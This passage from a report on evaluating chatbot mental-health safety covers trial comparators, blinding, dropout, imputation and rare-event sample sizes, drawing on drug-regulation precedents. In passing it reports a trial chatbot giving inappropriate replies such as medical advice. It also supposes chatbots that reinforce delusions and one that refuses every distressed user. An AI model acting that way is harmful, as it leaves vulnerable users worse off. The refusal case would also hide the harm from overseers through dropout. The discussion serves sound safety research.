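| Sham app | 26.7 | 21.3 | 22.6 | 20.0 |

In the first month, scores fell by 5.5 points with LifeBuoy and 5.3 with the sham. Without the sham group, the therapy would have seemed to be working already. LifeBuoy's advantage appeared at 60 days (0.48 standard deviations) and had shrunk to 0.29 by 120 days. This is good evidence that the therapy content reduced suicidal thoughts more than the sham did, although many participants had stopped answering by then. The trial is much less informative about self-harm, because the researchers estimated that each group was about ten times too small to detect a change in repeated self-harm.

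The juli trial used a much simpler control. Juli is a depression app that tracks mood, sleep and activity, suggests healthier habits and encourages journaling. In *Digitally managing depression*, Kandola, Edwards and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 908 people to juli or to a version that only asked them to pick one of five emoji faces each day. Among the 456 people who completed the eight weeks, depression scores, on a scale from 0 to 24, fell from about 16 to 10.8 with juli and 11.9 with the emoji version. The adjusted difference was 0.94 points, and it was no longer statistically significant when the researchers included everyone they had randomised.

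The control group, who rated their mood each day by picking an emoji, improved more than four-fifths as much as juli users. Both groups opened their app between four and five times a week, but juli users spent 17.8 minutes a week on it and the control group spent 2.4. The remaining difference in improvement may therefore be due to the extra attention rather than juli's content. But rating one's mood every day may itself relieve depression, which would make juli look less effective than it is. The trial supports at most a claim that juli is slightly better than a daily mood rating.

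The juli study doesn't support a claim that juli is safe. The juli group's odds of getting worse were 0.83 times those of the control group, but the interval runs from 0.38 to 1.81, so juli could have more than halved the odds or nearly doubled them. The researchers also used the PHQ-8, which omits the PHQ-9's question about suicidal thoughts.

*Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz, Mackin, Trudeau and colleagues, March 2025) tested Therabot, a generative AI therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. Dartmouth's *First Therapy Chatbot Trial Yields Mental Health Benefits* (2025) calls it the first clinical trial of such a chatbot. Researchers assigned 210 adults with major depression, generalised anxiety or a high risk of an eating disorder to Therabot or a waiting list. The Therabot group got daily prompts for four weeks and could use the chatbot for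 another four. They sent an average of 260 messages and spent about six hours with it. Symptoms of all three conditions improved significantly more in the Therabot group than in the waiting-list group, after both four and eight weeks.

Participants rated their bond with Therabot about as highly as patients in ordinary psychotherapy rate theirs with a therapist. That bond could be part of how the treatment works, but comparison with a waiting list can't show whether any friendly chatbot would have done as well. Heinz and colleagues call for a trial with an active control. Staff stepped in 15 times over safety concerns, such as expressions of suicidal thoughts, and corrected 13 inappropriate replies, such as medical advice. The trial therefore supports the claim that eight weeks with a supervised, purpose-built chatbot is better than waiting for it. It provides little evidence about how safe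 Therabot would be without the staff, and even less about a general-purpose chatbot.

### When the question is harm

A trial of benefit tests for a difference between groups, so using an effective product as the comparator makes the test harder to pass. The same comparator may make it easier to pass a test of whether a product does no harm, because an effective product can also be harmful. For example, if an older chatbot comforts lonely people but also reinforces delusions, a new chatbot would have difficulty relieving loneliness more than the older one does, but could easily do no worse on delusions.

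A waiting list is a weak comparison group. In *Effectiveness of a guided multicomponent internet and mobile gratitude training program*, depression scores rose by 30% or more for 13 of the 100 people in the programme and 21 of the 98 on the waiting list. The programme may have protected people, but waiting may also have made some worse, for example because they put off looking for other help.

Comparing a chatbot with a waiting list can hide harm. Suppose 15% of people on a waiting list deteriorate, compared with 10% of people given a sham chatbot, because attention and expectation help them. The real chatbot provides the same attention, but its replies make another 4% worse, so 14% of its users deteriorate. That is one fewer case per 100 people than on the waiting list and four more than with the sham. Both figures are accurate, but only the comparison with the sham reveals a harm that the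 developer could remove by improving the replies.

Comparing an app with a sham can also mislead. In the LifeBuoy trial, hospital-treated self-harm and suicide attempts were less common with the real app than with the sham. LifeBuoy may have prevented some of these events, or the sham's general tips about confidence may have left some suicidal people feeling worse. The researchers would have needed a third group with no app to tell these explanations apart.

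Expectations can also cause harm (the *nocebo effect*). Someone who has read that chatbots cause dependence may watch for signs of it, worry and report more symptoms, while people who know they have the "safer" version may report fewer. These effects should roughly cancel out if both groups get the same warnings and don't know which version they have, but not if the control group has no chatbot. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) found that students with a generative AI well-being app became less lonely than students on a waiting list. The researchers, three of whom have ties to the app's developer, acknowledge that feeling supported or wanting to give the expected answers may explain some of the effects.

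### A comparator for each reading of "mitigated"

| Reading | Comparator |
|---|---|
| Test | The previous model, on the same prompts |
| Exposure | Production traffic before the change |
| Version | The previous model, with users assigned at random |
| No-chatbot | Life without the chatbot, including any other help people would use |
| Acceptable-risk | Whatever the limit refers to, such as the help people would otherwise have used |

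Comparing a new model with the previous one largely avoids the placebo problem. The previous model has the same interface, gets similar amounts of attention and raises similar expectations, so it serves the same purpose as a well-made sham app.

A sham app would be the wrong comparator for a claim about how users fare compared with having no chatbot. If a chatbot helps people partly by giving them attention, they would lose that real benefit without it. A waiting list comes closer, but people who expect to get a product soon may behave differently from people who have never heard of it.

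Studies also differ in what they mean by "no chatbot". Kuta and colleagues told their control group not to use any chatbot for psychological support. In a five-week study by Chandra and colleagues, the control group used the internet and AI as usual. The second kind of control group is more realistic if people without ChatGPT would use a competitor, but it can't be used to measure the effect of chatbots in general. If participants already use the chatbot regularly, taking it away measures the effect of losing it. That loss may itself be distressing, which could make continued use look healthier than it is.

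In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or, as a control, playing word games such as Wordle. Both activities are solitary, involve typing, offer something new each day and reward regular use. The comparison therefore helps separate the effect of talking to a chatbot from that of a daily screen habit, which the OpenAI and MIT trial couldn't do.

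Among the 155 people who completed the study, the groups did not differ significantly in loneliness, social health or how they thought their daily activity had affected their relationships. The chatbot group reported a stronger desire for company and support on days 7 and 14, but not on day 21. People who saw the chatbot as more humanlike tended to say that it had helped their relationships more, yet they scored no differently on the social health questionnaire. Users' opinions of a chatbot's effects on them may therefore be a poor substitute for measuring those effects.

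With about 78 people per group, the confidence interval for the difference between them extends roughly 0.3 standard deviations either way, so a modest average harm or benefit is still possible. Among people who answered a follow-up survey four weeks later, 22% of the chatbot group had continued chatting, while 62% of the other group had continued playing the games. This is some evidence that Replika was less habit-forming than the games for people who were asked to try it by researchers. People who seek out a companion chatbot themselves may respond differently.

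### Hiding the version from users

*Blinding* means keeping participants, researchers or both from knowing who is in which group. It is uncommon in this field, and Kraiss and colleagues rated only 30% of trials as having a low risk of bias from participants or staff knowing the group assignments. But it is possible, since all but one participant in *Development of a Sham Smartphone App for Opioid Use Disorder* believed that the sham was a real treatment.

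The closest precedent for blinding people to a chatbot's version is a trial of Woebot, a therapy chatbot. In *Safety and User Experience of a Generative Artificial Intelligence Digital Mental Health Intervention* (2025), Campellone, Flom and colleagues, who all worked for Woebot's developer, gave 160 adults either the usual scripted version or one with text generated by a language model. After two weeks, 66% of the generative group and 34% of the scripted group correctly identified their version.

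The blinding probably worked, even though 66% of the generative group guessed their version correctly. If everyone had to choose one version or the other, 66% of the scripted group also guessed "generative", so about 80 of the 160 guesses were right, as expected by chance.

Blinding users to a new version of ChatGPT would be harder than in the Woebot trial, where software checked every message and reply, and users could never talk freely with the language model. Regular ChatGPT users may recognise a new version by its tone or read about its release. A developer could hide the version's name, tell participants only that it is comparing two versions, and change the safety behaviour without changing the personality. It should also ask participants to guess their version and publish the guesses for each group. When a change is impossible to hide, such as a new crisis banner, hospital records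 and assessments by interviewers who don't know the participant's version are more trustworthy than users' own ratings.

### Randomising people to a version believed worse

If a developer believes that its new model is safer, a randomised trial means leaving some people with the model it believes is more dangerous. This is a serious objection to running a trial, and a decisive one when the behaviour is clearly dangerous, such as explaining suicide methods. A developer should therefore randomise only the changes whose effects are uncertain.

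For those changes, the developer may be wrong about which version is safer, just as doctors were wrong about the heart drugs in the CAST trial. Suppose a developer keeps 100,000 people on the old version for a month, and that version causes one more serious event per 100,000 users than the new one. On average, that group would have one extra event. If the new version is instead worse by the same amount, releasing it to 900 million people would cause 9,000 extra events a month. A real comparison would need more than 100,000 people to detect so rare a harm, so it would put more people at risk. A lower expected total also doesn't help the participant who is harmed, which is a good reason to ask participants for consent.

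A *staggered release* can reduce the disadvantage to the comparison group. The developer randomly chooses who gets the new version first, and everyone else keeps the current version until their turn. If the developer would have released the update gradually anyway, the trial doesn't lengthen the average wait. But the comparison ends when the last group gets the update, which may be too soon to detect dependence or a relapse. Extending the wait brings back the objection to withholding the update, especially if the developer keeps a long-term holdback group.

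Developers can also exclude people at high risk. The Woebot trial excluded anyone who had attempted suicide in the past year or had a suicide plan, and Kuta and colleagues excluded people in psychiatric treatment. This protects those people during the trial but leaves no evidence about them. LifeBuoy's exclusion of people with recent psychotic or bipolar diagnoses leaves the same gap.

The LifeBuoy trial shows that researchers don't always need to exclude everyone at high risk. All its participants had recently had suicidal thoughts, and about 60% had attempted suicide at some point. An ethics committee let the researchers give a third of them a sham app. The sham included a safety plan, participants could continue other treatment, and the sham group got LifeBuoy at the end. The researchers reported adverse events to a data safety monitoring board and withdrew anyone who blamed a serious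 event on the app or the trial.

A chatbot trial would need a similar board of people from outside the company. The board should see the results for each group while the researchers stay blinded, and be able to end the trial if harm in either group crosses a limit set in advance. The Woebot researchers had guidelines for stopping after a serious safety event, but a developer that applies such guidelines itself has a commercial interest in the decision. The board should also have authority over the new version's wider release, since stopping the trial would do little good if the developer then gave everyone the more harmful version.

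## People who drop out of the study

A safety board can act only on the harms it knows about, and researchers lose track of many participants. In the juli trial, only about half the participants completed the eight weeks. If the people who leave are doing worse than those who stay, a trial can make a harmful chatbot look safe.

### Stopping use and leaving the study

*Attrition* means losing participants before anyone has measured their outcomes. A participant who chats every day but ignores every survey counts towards it, while one who stops using the chatbot but keeps answering surveys does not.

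The share of people who stop using a treatment can be much higher than the share who drop out of the study. *Digital therapeutics for mental health* (Nwosu, Boardman and colleagues, 2022) describes a trial of Somryst, a digital treatment for insomnia, in which only 60% of people completed all six modules. Only 9% of the treatment group had dropped out of the study by the end of the treatment period, so the researchers still knew how well most of the people who hadn't finished the course were sleeping.

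In a study of harm, people who stop using the product are especially informative. They may have stopped because they got bored, felt better, or were frightened by the chatbot. Researchers can find out which by continuing to survey them.

Missing outcomes always make a result less precise, but they don't always bias it. If people drop out for reasons unrelated to their mental health, such as a broken phone, those who remain are a smaller but fair sample. Statisticians call this *missing completely at random*. If lonely people drop out more often, researchers can correct for it as long as the lonely people who left fared about as well as those who stayed. This is confusingly called *missing at random*. The worst case is *missing not at random*, where people leave because of the outcome itself. Someone who becomes manic in week three may never fill in the week-four survey, and researchers may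 not be able to tell why from their earlier answers.

*Differential attrition*, when dropout rates differ between the groups, is a warning sign because random assignment makes the groups alike only at the start. It doesn't bias the result if people leave for reasons unrelated to the outcome. Even when the rates are equal, the result can be badly biased if different kinds of people leave each group.

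### How many people leave

*Attrition in Conversational Agent–Delivered Mental Health Interventions* (Jabir, Lin and colleagues, 2024) pooled 41 randomised trials of mental health programs that talk with their users. On average, 21.8% of the people assigned to such a program left before the final assessment (95% interval 16.7% to 27.4%). The average was 18.1% in trials of up to eight weeks and 26.6% in longer ones. Six trials lost more than half of the people assigned to the program. The search for trials ended in June 2022 and most of the programs followed scripted rules, so people may leave trials of today's chatbots at a different rate.

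The odds of dropping out were 1.28 times as high with the program as in the control groups. In the shorter trials, the odds ratio was 1.52 against waiting lists but 0.96 against active controls, perhaps because people on a waiting list have a reason to stay until they get the product. A waiting list can therefore distort a result by changing who stays in the study, as well as by affecting the people who wait.

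Published dropout rates may also be too low. Nwosu and colleagues cite a 2020 meta-analysis of 18 trials of depression apps, in which the average dropout rate was 26.2%. The estimate rose to 47.8% after the researchers adjusted for *publication bias*, the tendency for some kinds of results to go unpublished.

The difference in dropout between groups can be small. In *Differential attrition and engagement in randomized controlled trials* (2024), de Miquel, Haro and colleagues pooled trials of online mental health programs at work. By the end of treatment, average attrition was 31.7% with the program and 24.5% without it, but the pooled risk ratio, which gives more weight to more precise trials, was only 1.04. At the last follow-up, average attrition was about 30% in both groups.

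A small experiment shows how a study's own rules can create differential attrition. In *A Gamified Mobile App That Helps People Develop the Metacognitive Skills*, Amo, Prentice and Lieder (2023) randomly assigned 200 people to an app group or a control group for two weeks. Both groups filled in a report every evening, and for seven days the app group also practised coping skills each morning with an app called InsightApp. Fifty-nine people in the app group and 83 in the control group finished. If each group started with 100 people, attrition was 41% and 17% respectively.

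Of the 58 people lost, the researchers excluded 50 for not taking part on enough days. The app group had more to do each day and so more ways to miss that requirement, which could explain much of the difference in dropout between the groups. Comparing two versions of a chatbot avoids this problem because both groups have the same tasks. If one version still loses many more people, something about it is probably driving them away, and the researchers need to find out what.

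### The OpenAI and MIT trial

Attrition is a much bigger problem in the trial that OpenAI ran with MIT. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked participants to talk to ChatGPT, running GPT-4o, for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to one of nine combinations of chat format and topic. Participants used text, a formal, distant voice, or a warm, expressive voice. They discussed whatever they liked, a daily personal prompt (such as what they were most grateful for), or a daily impersonal one (such as how history shaped modern technology).

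People who used the chatbot more did worse on all four of the trial's outcomes. The table gives the difference associated with one standard deviation more daily use. One model predicts scores at the end of the month, and the other uses the scores from every week.

| Outcome (scale) | End of month | Every week |
|---|---|---|
| Loneliness (1 to 4) | +0.03 | +0.03 |
| Social contact (0 to 5) | −0.05 | −0.03 |
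| Emotional dependence (1 to 5) | +0.11 | +0.03 |
| Problematic use (1 to 5) | +0.04 | +0.02 |

These differences are small, but most participants barely exceeded the required five minutes a day. The average was 5.3 minutes, and the heaviest user averaged 27.7. When Phang and colleagues divided participants into tenths by total use, social contact fell significantly among the heaviest users, while dependence and problematic use rose significantly. But participants who had less social contact at the start also used the chatbot slightly more, so heavy use may not have caused the decline.

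The trial also can't show ChatGPT's average effect on people, because it had no group without a chatbot. Fang and colleagues acknowledge that holidays or the season could explain the slight falls in loneliness and social contact.

Random assignment does allow a comparison between voice and text. After adjusting for time spent, Fang and colleagues found slightly less loneliness, dependence and problematic use with either voice than with text. But people in the voice groups talked for longer, at 5.6 and 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text. If longer use is harmful, adjusting for time hides the harm that voice does by keeping people talking. The regression's reported degrees of freedom also fit 4,905 observations, not 981 people, so it seems to have counted each participant five times, which would make the results look more certain than they are. In the model that allows for repeated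 measurements of the same person, voice and text don't differ significantly on any outcome, although averaging over all the weeks could hide an effect that appears late.

#### Who is missing

All these results come from the 981 people who completed the study, out of 2,539 who enrolled. That is 39%, compared with 89% in the Kirk trial, which also lasted four weeks. But "completed" has a demanding definition here. According to Fang and colleagues, the researchers excluded people who

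- missed the daily task three days in a row within a week;
- averaged fewer than 10 messages per session, or filled in the daily survey after little or no chatting;
- failed to complete a weekly or final survey within 72 hours;
- didn't stick to their assigned mode, text or voice.

Phang and colleagues describe the rules differently in their appendix, where people could miss up to three days in a row and needed at least 10 conversations in their assigned mode over the whole month. The two sets of rules could select different people, and neither paper gives the number excluded under each rule. It is therefore unknown how many of the 1,558 missing people (61%) quit, how many answered late and how many didn't chat enough.

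For a study of harm, the main problem with these rules is that they treat people who stop using the chatbot as having left the study. Someone who found the chatbot upsetting in week two and stopped talking to it would be left out of the results, even if they were willing to answer every remaining survey, so the study could miss their distress. It could also miss dependence, because someone so absorbed in the chatbot that they forgot the surveys would be left out too. But excluding people who hardly used the chatbot could also remove many who were doing well, so the overall direction of the bias is unclear.

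The papers don't break down the losses by condition or by week. Fang and colleagues say they spread participants evenly across the conditions, which would mean about 282 in each. The smallest condition ended with 99 people and the average was 109, so no condition lost many more people than average. This is somewhat reassuring about differential attrition, but it doesn't show that the same kinds of people left each condition.

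The timing of dropout matters most for dependence and problematic use, which were first measured at the end of week one. Anyone who left before then has no score on either scale. For loneliness and social contact, researchers could at least compare the starting scores of people who left with those of people who stayed, but Fang and colleagues describe the characteristics of only the 981 who stayed.

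### A benefit that reverses

Losses on this scale can seriously damage a study's results. In a hypothetical trial, a developer randomly assigns 1,000 people to its new model and 1,000 to the old one, and 600 people drop out of each group.

| | New model | Old model |
|---|---|---|
| Deteriorated, among 400 who completed | 8 (2%) | 16 (4%) |
| Deteriorated, among 600 who were lost | 30 (5%) | 18 (3%) |
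| Deteriorated, among all 1,000 | 38 (3.8%) | 34 (3.4%) |

The developer sees only the first row and announces that the new model halves the risk of deterioration. (A gap of 8 against 16 could also arise by chance, but set that aside.) In fact, slightly more people deteriorated on the new model. If each group loses the same share of its participants,

overall difference = share kept × difference among completers + share lost × difference among the lost.

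Here, that is 0.4 × (−2) + 0.6 × (+2) = +0.4 percentage points. Attrition is the same in both groups, so a check for differential attrition would not have detected a problem.

If the new model refuses every distressed user, dropout could easily make it look safer than the old model. Many of those users give up on the chatbot and the study, leaving mostly people who were never in much danger. The old model keeps distressed people talking, so more of them stay in the study to report that they have got worse.

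#### Multiple imputation

Researchers can use *multiple imputation* to predict the outcomes of people who drop out, based on what they know about each person. Suppose everyone in the example answered a short mood survey in week two. Among the people who completed the study, 11% of those whose mood had dropped by week two later deteriorated, compared with 1% of the others.

| | Mood had dropped | Mood had not dropped | Expected to deteriorate |
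|---|---|---|---|
| Completed, new model | 40 | 360 | 8 |
| Completed, old model | 120 | 280 | 16 |
| Lost, new model | 240 | 360 | 30 |
| Lost, old model | 120 | 480 | 18 |

For the people lost from the new model, the expected number is 240 × 0.11 + 360 × 0.01 = 30. A computer randomly marks each missing person as deteriorated or not, using these probabilities, and repeats the process to create perhaps 50 complete datasets. The researchers analyse each one and average the results. To reflect the uncertainty in the guesses, they calculate the variance of the final estimate as

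total variance = *W* + (1 + 1/*m*) × *B*,

where *W* is the average variance within a dataset, *B* is the variance between datasets and *m* is the number of datasets. A proper analysis also varies the 11% and 1% from one dataset to the next, because those are estimates too.

In this case, imputation recovers the true totals of 38 and 34 on average, because the week-two survey recorded drops in mood before people left. Without the survey, the researchers would know only which model each missing person had. They would have to apply the completers' rates of 2% and 4% to the missing people, giving totals of 20 and 40, and the false benefit would remain. Imputation would also fail if, among people whose mood had dropped, those who left were more likely to deteriorate than those who stayed. No statistical check on the available data can rule this out, but tracing even a random sample of the missing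 people could.

#### Worst-case bounds

Another approach is to assume nothing about the people who dropped out and calculate the worst and best possible results. If all 600 people lost from the new model deteriorated and none of those lost from the old model did, the totals are 608 and 16. If the reverse is true, they are 8 and 616. The new model's effect therefore lies somewhere between 59 percentage points worse and 61 points better, a range too wide to show whether it is better or worse than the old one.

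The width of this range is the sum of the shares lost from the two groups. If each group lost only 2% of its people, the range would span 4 percentage points, more than the total rate of deterioration in the example. Worst-case bounds are therefore useful for rare harms only when researchers have outcomes for almost everyone, for example from hospital and death records.

A *tipping-point analysis*, which shows how badly the missing people must have fared for the benefit to disappear, is often more informative. Suppose the people who dropped out of the old model's group deteriorated at the same 4% rate as its completers, so that 40 people in that group deteriorated in total. The new model then loses its advantage if 32 of its 600 missing people deteriorated, a rate of 5.3%, which is less than three times the rate among its completers. This is quite plausible because distressed people often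 leave studies, so the developer shouldn't claim a benefit.

#### Deciding what to estimate

Before choosing any of these methods, researchers need to decide whether to count harm that happens after a person stops using the chatbot. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which drug regulators and companies agree on common standards, addressed this kind of question in its 2019 guideline E9(R1). The guideline asks researchers to define an *estimand*, a precise description of the effect they want to estimate. The estimand specifies the treatments, the population, the endpoint, how to summarise the difference between treatments, and how to handle events such as stopping treatment.

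The guideline describes five strategies for handling such events. To apply them to the example, suppose that everyone lost from the study had stopped using the chatbot, and that those who deteriorated did so after they stopped. Suppose also that another 50 people quit the new model and another 20 quit the old one because it distressed them, but that none of these 70 deteriorated.

| Strategy | What it counts | New model | Old model |
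|---|---|---|---|
| Treatment policy | All deterioration, before or after stopping | 38 | 34 |
| While on treatment | Deterioration before stopping | 8 | 16 |
| Composite | Deterioration, or quitting in distress | 88 | 54 |
| Hypothetical | Deterioration if nobody had stopped | Unknown | Unknown |
| Principal stratum | Deterioration among people who would keep using either model | Unknown | Unknown |

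The choice of strategy can reverse the result even when no data are missing. A developer that counted only deterioration during use could correctly report 8 against 16, but this wouldn't support a claim that the new version harms fewer people. If a chatbot upsets someone so much that they quit and then deteriorate, that person should be counted. The treatment-policy strategy best fits that claim, but the composite result should be reported alongside it because distress that makes people quit is also a harm.

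Comparing only the people who completed the study doesn't answer the last question in the table either. Those who kept using the new model may be quite different from those who kept using the old one, and nobody knows which of them would have stayed whichever model they were given.

E9(R1) treats stopping use and missing data as separate problems. Researchers who choose the treatment-policy strategy still have to collect outcomes from people who have left. A chatbot trial should therefore keep surveying everyone it randomised, however little they use the chatbot. Its report should state how many people were lost from each group each week, and why.

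### Production traffic loses people too

Figures from production traffic have the same flaw, but there is no list of participants to reveal it. Suppose 1,000 users show signs of delusions in their conversations in one month. By the next month, 300 of them have become too unwell to use the chatbot or have moved to a competitor, and 100 new people show signs of delusions. The developer's count falls from 1,000 to 800, an apparent improvement of 20%, just as it would if those 300 people had recovered.

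Phang and colleagues followed heavy users of ChatGPT's voice mode over three months to see whether signs of emotional use, such as pet names, became more or less common in each person's conversations. For most people, the signs stayed level or declined. But the analysis included only people who had used the chatbot on at least 14 days, roughly half of the group, so it missed anyone who had a terrible first week and never came back. Phang and colleagues don't present the trend as evidence that ChatGPT became safer, and they note that they knew too little about users' lives to explain the changes.

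Outside trials, apps can lose nearly all their users. Nwosu and colleagues cite a study of 93 mental well-being apps in which the median app kept 3.9% of its users after 15 days. General-purpose chatbots probably keep far more because people also use them for work and homework, but the users who leave may still be the ones the developer most needs to know about.

Dropout can bias the results even when users are randomly assigned to the old or new version, if the developer compares only the people still active on each. The developer has to count everyone it assigned, including those who left. Even then, chat logs aren't enough, because a person who has quit receives no harmful replies and so looks as safe as someone who is doing well. The developer can report how many people stopped using each version, but a higher number could mean that the version drove distressed people away or helped dependent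 users cut down. To tell which happened, someone has to contact the people who left and ask how they are.

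## Rare events and the designs that can detect them

A trial that keeps in touch with every participant can still miss suicides and psychotic episodes, because they are too rare to turn up in a group of ordinary size. Suppose a developer follows 1,000 users of a new model for a month and none of them becomes psychotic. If each user's risk is *p*, the chance of seeing no cases among *n* users is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The largest risk that is still compatible with this result, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes the chance equal to 5%:

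(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

This is the *rule of three*, which was also the basis for the 0.5% limit for Ash. Here it gives 3/1,000, so the developer has ruled out only monthly risks above about 0.3%. 0.3% of ChatGPT's 900 million weekly users is 2.7 million people. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) reminded doctors of the rule because surgeons were claiming zero deaths, or even zero complications, from new keyhole operations.

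The 0.3% limit also applies only to people like the participants. *Antidepressants and Suicide Risk* notes that single drug trials rarely include enough suicidal acts to test for an effect, partly because they usually exclude people who are acutely suicidal. Several of the chatbot trials described earlier also excluded them.

### How many people a trial needs

To compare two versions of a chatbot, researchers first choose the smallest difference they want to be able to detect. They usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm if there is no difference, and ask for 80% *power*, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it is real. With event rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, each group then needs about

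*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)) / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

people. The table applies this to three outcomes. The 0.15% is OpenAI's estimate of the share of users who show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. The 0.215% comes from *The PRINTEMPS study*, the protocol for a French trial of a suicide-prevention app, and the suicide rate is close to the 14.1 per 100,000 that Garnett and Zehner (2025), in *Changes in Suicide Rates in the United States From 2022 to 2023*, give for 2023.

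| Outcome | Fall to detect | People per group | Expected events |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signs of suicidal planning in a week's conversations | 0.15% to 0.075% | 31,000 | 47 and 24 |
| Suicide or attempted suicide within a year | 0.215% to 0.172% | 164,000 | 350 and 280 |
| Suicide within a year | 14 to 11.2 per 100,000 | 2.5 million | 350 and 280 |

The last two rows both describe a 20% fall, and each requires about 630 events in total. The number of events limits what a study of rare harm can detect, so a study of a rarer event needs more people to reach the same number. The French researchers wanted to detect a smaller fall, from 0.215% to 0.190%, and calculated that they would need 1,229,350 people if they randomised individuals.

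A developer could run the study in the first row in an afternoon, but it would count messages, including false alarms, rather than suicides. The study in the third row needs to follow 5 million people for a year. No university could recruit that many, but it is about 0.6% of ChatGPT's weekly users. Only a company with hundreds of millions of users could run such a study, and even that company can't see the outcome in its own data, because a user who dies stops logging in, as does anyone who quits.

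National statistics can't settle whether chatbots cause or prevent suicides. *Mortality in the United States* (Ahmad, Cisewski and Anderson, 2026) reports 48,824 US deaths by suicide in 2024 and a provisional 48,789 in 2025. The similar totals don't show that chatbots made no difference, because chance alone could move the total by about 600 from one year to the next. Even if nothing else in the country had changed, these figures could hide several hundred deaths caused or prevented by chatbots.

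A study of people at higher risk needs fewer participants. If users who have mentioned suicidal thoughts die by suicide at ten times the general rate, a study restricted to them needs about 250,000 people per group instead of 2.5 million. The developer has to pick these users from conversations that took place before it assigned users to versions. Otherwise the new version could change who mentions suicide, and the two groups would no longer be alike.

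### Antidepressants and a stop-smoking drug

Drug regulators have also studied rare psychiatric harms by pooling many small trials or by ordering one large trial with a broader endpoint.

When the FDA suspected that antidepressants made some children and adolescents suicidal, it pooled 24 placebo-controlled trials with 4,582 patients. The pooled results imply that roughly 2% of patients on placebo and 4% on a drug had suicidal thoughts or behaviour. A trial of average size, with about 190 patients split roughly evenly, would therefore have about two cases in the placebo group and four in the drug group, a difference that often arises by chance. Only one of the 24 trials found a statistically significant increase, and its confidence interval ran from 1.02 to 20.92 times the placebo risk. In the pooled data, the risk on a drug was 1.95 times the risk on placebo (1.28 to 2.98), or one to three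 extra cases per 100 patients treated.

The pooling worked because the reviewers compared drug with placebo inside each trial before combining the results, which preserved the benefit of randomisation. They also had records for individual patients. But nobody in any of the trials died by suicide, so the analysis provides no direct evidence about deaths. The increase appeared in reports of suicidal events but not in answers to the suicide questions on the trials' depression scales (risk ratios of 0.92 and 0.93), and the reviewers couldn't explain the discrepancy.

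AI companies could pool trials in the same way. Studies that are each too small to detect a doubling of risk could detect it together, as long as the companies all asked about suicide the same way and shared individual results. However, a pooled figure would describe the average chatbot, so one bad product could go unnoticed among several good ones.

The second precedent began with case reports, as the concern about chatbots did. Some people taking varenicline (sold as Chantix) to stop smoking had become hostile, depressed or suicidal. In 2009 the FDA put a boxed warning, its most prominent kind, on varenicline and bupropion, another stop-smoking drug. It also required the manufacturers to run a trial, EAGLES, which enrolled 8,144 smokers in 16 countries. About half of the smokers had a stable psychiatric disorder. Researchers randomly assigned participants to varenicline, bupropion, nicotine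 patches or placebo for 12 weeks and followed them for another 12.

Even 8,000 people are far too few for a study of suicide, because at the general US rate about half a death would be expected among them in 24 weeks. The researchers therefore used a *composite endpoint*, which counts a person as having an event if any of several things happens to them. *Estimation of risk of neuropsychiatric adverse events* (Beard, Jackson and colleagues, 2021) lists its 16 categories, which include agitation, panic, delusions, mania, and suicidal thoughts and behaviour. Four that are common in nicotine withdrawal, such as anxiety, counted only if they were severe. Interviewers asked about these problems at every clinic visit and recorded them whether or not the drug seemed responsible. This broad endpoint allowed the researchers to plan for event rates of 3.5% in people without a psychiatric disorder and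 7% in people with one.

The differences between varenicline and placebo, in percentage points with 95% intervals, were as follows.

| Group | Difference in risk |
|---|---|
| Everyone | +0.3 (−0.9 to 1.5) |
| No psychiatric disorder | −1.1 (−2.3 to 0.1) |
| Psychiatric disorder | +1.6 (−0.4 to 3.6) |

None of these is statistically significant, but that can mean either that the drug is harmless or that the trial was too small. Beard and colleagues tried to distinguish the two using *Bayes factors*. A Bayes factor is the probability of the data if the drug has an effect of the expected size, divided by their probability if it has no effect. A value below 1/3 counts as evidence of no effect. For varenicline, the Bayes factor was 0.07 in the whole trial but 0.52 among people with a psychiatric disorder, so the data were inconclusive for the people doctors were most worried about.

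In December 2016 the FDA (2016) removed the boxed warning about these effects from both drugs. By its own count, clinically significant events occurred in 12.2% of people with a psychiatric disorder who took varenicline and 9.5% of those who took placebo, a difference of borderline statistical significance. The FDA judged that the risk was lower than it had suspected, though it did not conclude that the risk was zero. It also judged that most of the events were not serious and that the benefit of quitting outweighed them. In the same group of patients, 18% on varenicline stayed off cigarettes from week 9 to week 24, compared with 8% on placebo. A developer that wants to follow this precedent would have to measure its chatbot's benefits as carefully as its harms, and keep telling vulnerable users about the remaining risk.

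The choice of events in a composite can also determine the result. *Antidepressants for smoking cessation*, a Cochrane review, concluded that bupropion does increase psychiatric adverse events, although more than 95% of its data on these events came from EAGLES. The reviewers think their result may differ from that of EAGLES because they counted events of any severity. For a chatbot, a composite might include a suicide attempt, a psychiatric admission, and a new delusional or manic episode confirmed by a clinician. The developer should fix the list before the trial and report each part separately, since a fall in mild agitation could otherwise mask a rise in suicide attempts.

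### How much worse is acceptable

Mitigation claims often amount to saying that users of the new version are no worse off. No trial can show that two versions are exactly equal, so researchers decide in advance the largest worsening they will accept, called the *non-inferiority margin*. The new version passes if the whole confidence interval for the worsening lies below that margin.

EAGLES wasn't a formal non-inferiority trial, but its results show how much depends on the margin. With a margin of 3 percentage points, varenicline would have passed for all participants combined, where the interval's upper limit was 1.5, but failed for people with a psychiatric disorder, where the upper limit was 3.6. With a margin of 4 points, it would have passed in both analyses. Anyone who sets the margin after seeing the results can therefore choose whether the drug passes.

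For a chatbot, even a tiny margin covers many people. Suppose 0.15% of users show signs of suicidal planning and the developer accepts an increase of up to 0.05 percentage points. If the two versions are equal, a trial needs about 94,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of showing that any increase is within that margin. With 900 million weekly users, the developer would be willing to call the new version "no worse" even if up to 450,000 more people a week showed those signs. Outsiders can judge the margin much more easily when it is stated as a number of people.

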